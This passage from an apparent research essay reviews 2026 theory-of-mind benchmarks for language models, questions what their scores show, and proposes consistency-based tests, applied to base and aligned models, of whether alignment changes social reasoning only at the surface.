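Recent tests divide social reasoning more finely. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 aligned models on 8,513 questions in Chinese and English, based on 46 psychological tasks. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max got more than 80% right overall. Most scores for emotions, desires and non-literal language were between 80% and 95%, while scores for beliefs and knowledge varied widely between models. On questions about what another person can perceive, the median score was about 20%, below the 25% expected from random guessing, even though the human annotators agreed on every answer.

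These scores seem to fit the surface view's prediction that feelings are easy and beliefs harder, but the details fit less well. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on emotions that people hide, which don't show on a face, but only 62% on whether someone knows something given what they have seen, which most young children can answer. The very low scores for perception may also reflect difficulty with spatial reasoning more than with reasoning about minds. One of these tasks is to work out what a scene looks like from someone else's position. The researchers could not get GPT-5.1 to write new versions of it, so they created them by swapping the objects in five examples, which means that a model that fails those five puzzles fails the whole task.

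*ZenGen* (2026) introduced SoMBench, a harder benchmark that covers newer models and has 3,481 questions about 284 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.1%, GPT-5.4 69.4%, GPT-5.5 69.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 63.5%. Average scores across 20 models were 65.9% for working out mental states, 69.3% for strategic interaction and 67.7% for social norms. Models did worst at noticing inconsistent beliefs (41.2%) and inferring deep motives (42.4%).

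The same models average about 59% on both short and long scenarios. Every question belongs to one of the three abilities, so the scores by ability, which are all above 65%, cannot be on the same basis as those averages. The scores by ability may still be useful for comparing one ability with another. The researchers also chose many of the questions because models had got them wrong, which lowers the scores.

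The format of the question mattered more than the ability it tested. Models averaged 94.5% when they had to choose one answer and 55.6% when they had to choose all the correct ones. *ZenGen* attributes the drop to models that notice one social cue and miss the others. But arithmetic could explain much of the drop, even if models understand the scenes equally well in both formats. A model that judges each of four options correctly 86.5% of the time, independently, will get all four right only 0.865⁴ = 56% of the time.

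Neither benchmark includes base models or the strongest models of late 2026. *ZenGen* also reports a training recipe that improved Qwen models on five social tests, which will make high scores even harder to interpret.

### What would count

The claim that alignment improves only the surface is untestable if sceptics dismiss every success as pattern matching. The opposite claim is also untestable if its defenders blame every failure on the prompt. Both sides need to say in advance what results would change their minds.

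Hu and colleagues think behavioural tests can still be useful, and recommend ones that change the setting while keeping the principle. For example, a model might learn from scenes in which someone crosses a bridge to avoid walking round a pit, and then have to predict what a person will do at a wall with a hole in it. *OmniToM* (2026) has models set out people's beliefs explicitly, which gives researchers more to check than a single answer, although a model can still list beliefs that it never uses. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) proposes tests based on Schelling points, which are choices that people converge on without communicating because each expects the other to make them.

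Consistency seems the most promising criterion for the dispute about alignment, because it can be applied to culture. Researchers could ask a model what share of hungry guests at a given table would refuse dumplings twice, and what share of full guests would. In a separate prompt, they could say that half the guests at that table are hungry and ask how likely it is that a guest who has refused twice is hungry. If the model answers 90% and 100% to the first two questions, it should answer about 47% to the last. If it answers 5%, it can state the custom but has not used it to interpret the guest.

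This test needs no answer key, so it would not reward a model for repeating the majority view of a culture. A model could be consistent and still wrong, so researchers would have to compare its figures of 90% and 100% with what guests from that culture do. They could also invent a custom, such as a village where hungry guests praise the pot and full ones praise the cook. A model could not have memorised what guests there want, so it would have to work that out and then apply the custom in a new situation, such as the offer of a lift home.

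Running these questions on a base model and its aligned version would test each view. The results would count against the surface view if the aligned model's predictions and inferences were more consistent with each other than the base model's, especially for unfamiliar customs. They would support it if the aligned model gave better single answers but was no more consistent. If both versions were equally and highly consistent, the base model already had the ability. People should take the test too, because they also show the "thinks" bias and a model should not have to be more consistent than they are.

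The best evidence inside a model would be a representation of what the guest wants that the model uses wherever her wishes matter. If researchers changed that representation from "full" to "hungry", the model should expect her to accept a third offer, explain her smile as politeness and advise the host to ask again. Its answers about the host's own appetite and the number of dumplings left should stay the same. The check on the host matters because OLMo 2 13B seemed to attribute Sean's mistake to Anna, who knew where the book was. If the change affected only the answer to "Does she want more?", the model could report what the guest wants but would not use that information elsewhere. Comparing the effects before and after alignment would show whether training had connected the representation to more of the model's behaviour.

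The dispute about alignment depends on whether post-training changes how well a model's conclusions about a person fit together and how widely the model uses them. Researchers can measure both. None of this would establish that a model reasons as people do, which psychologists could not confirm until they agree on how people reason, but the dispute does not depend on that.
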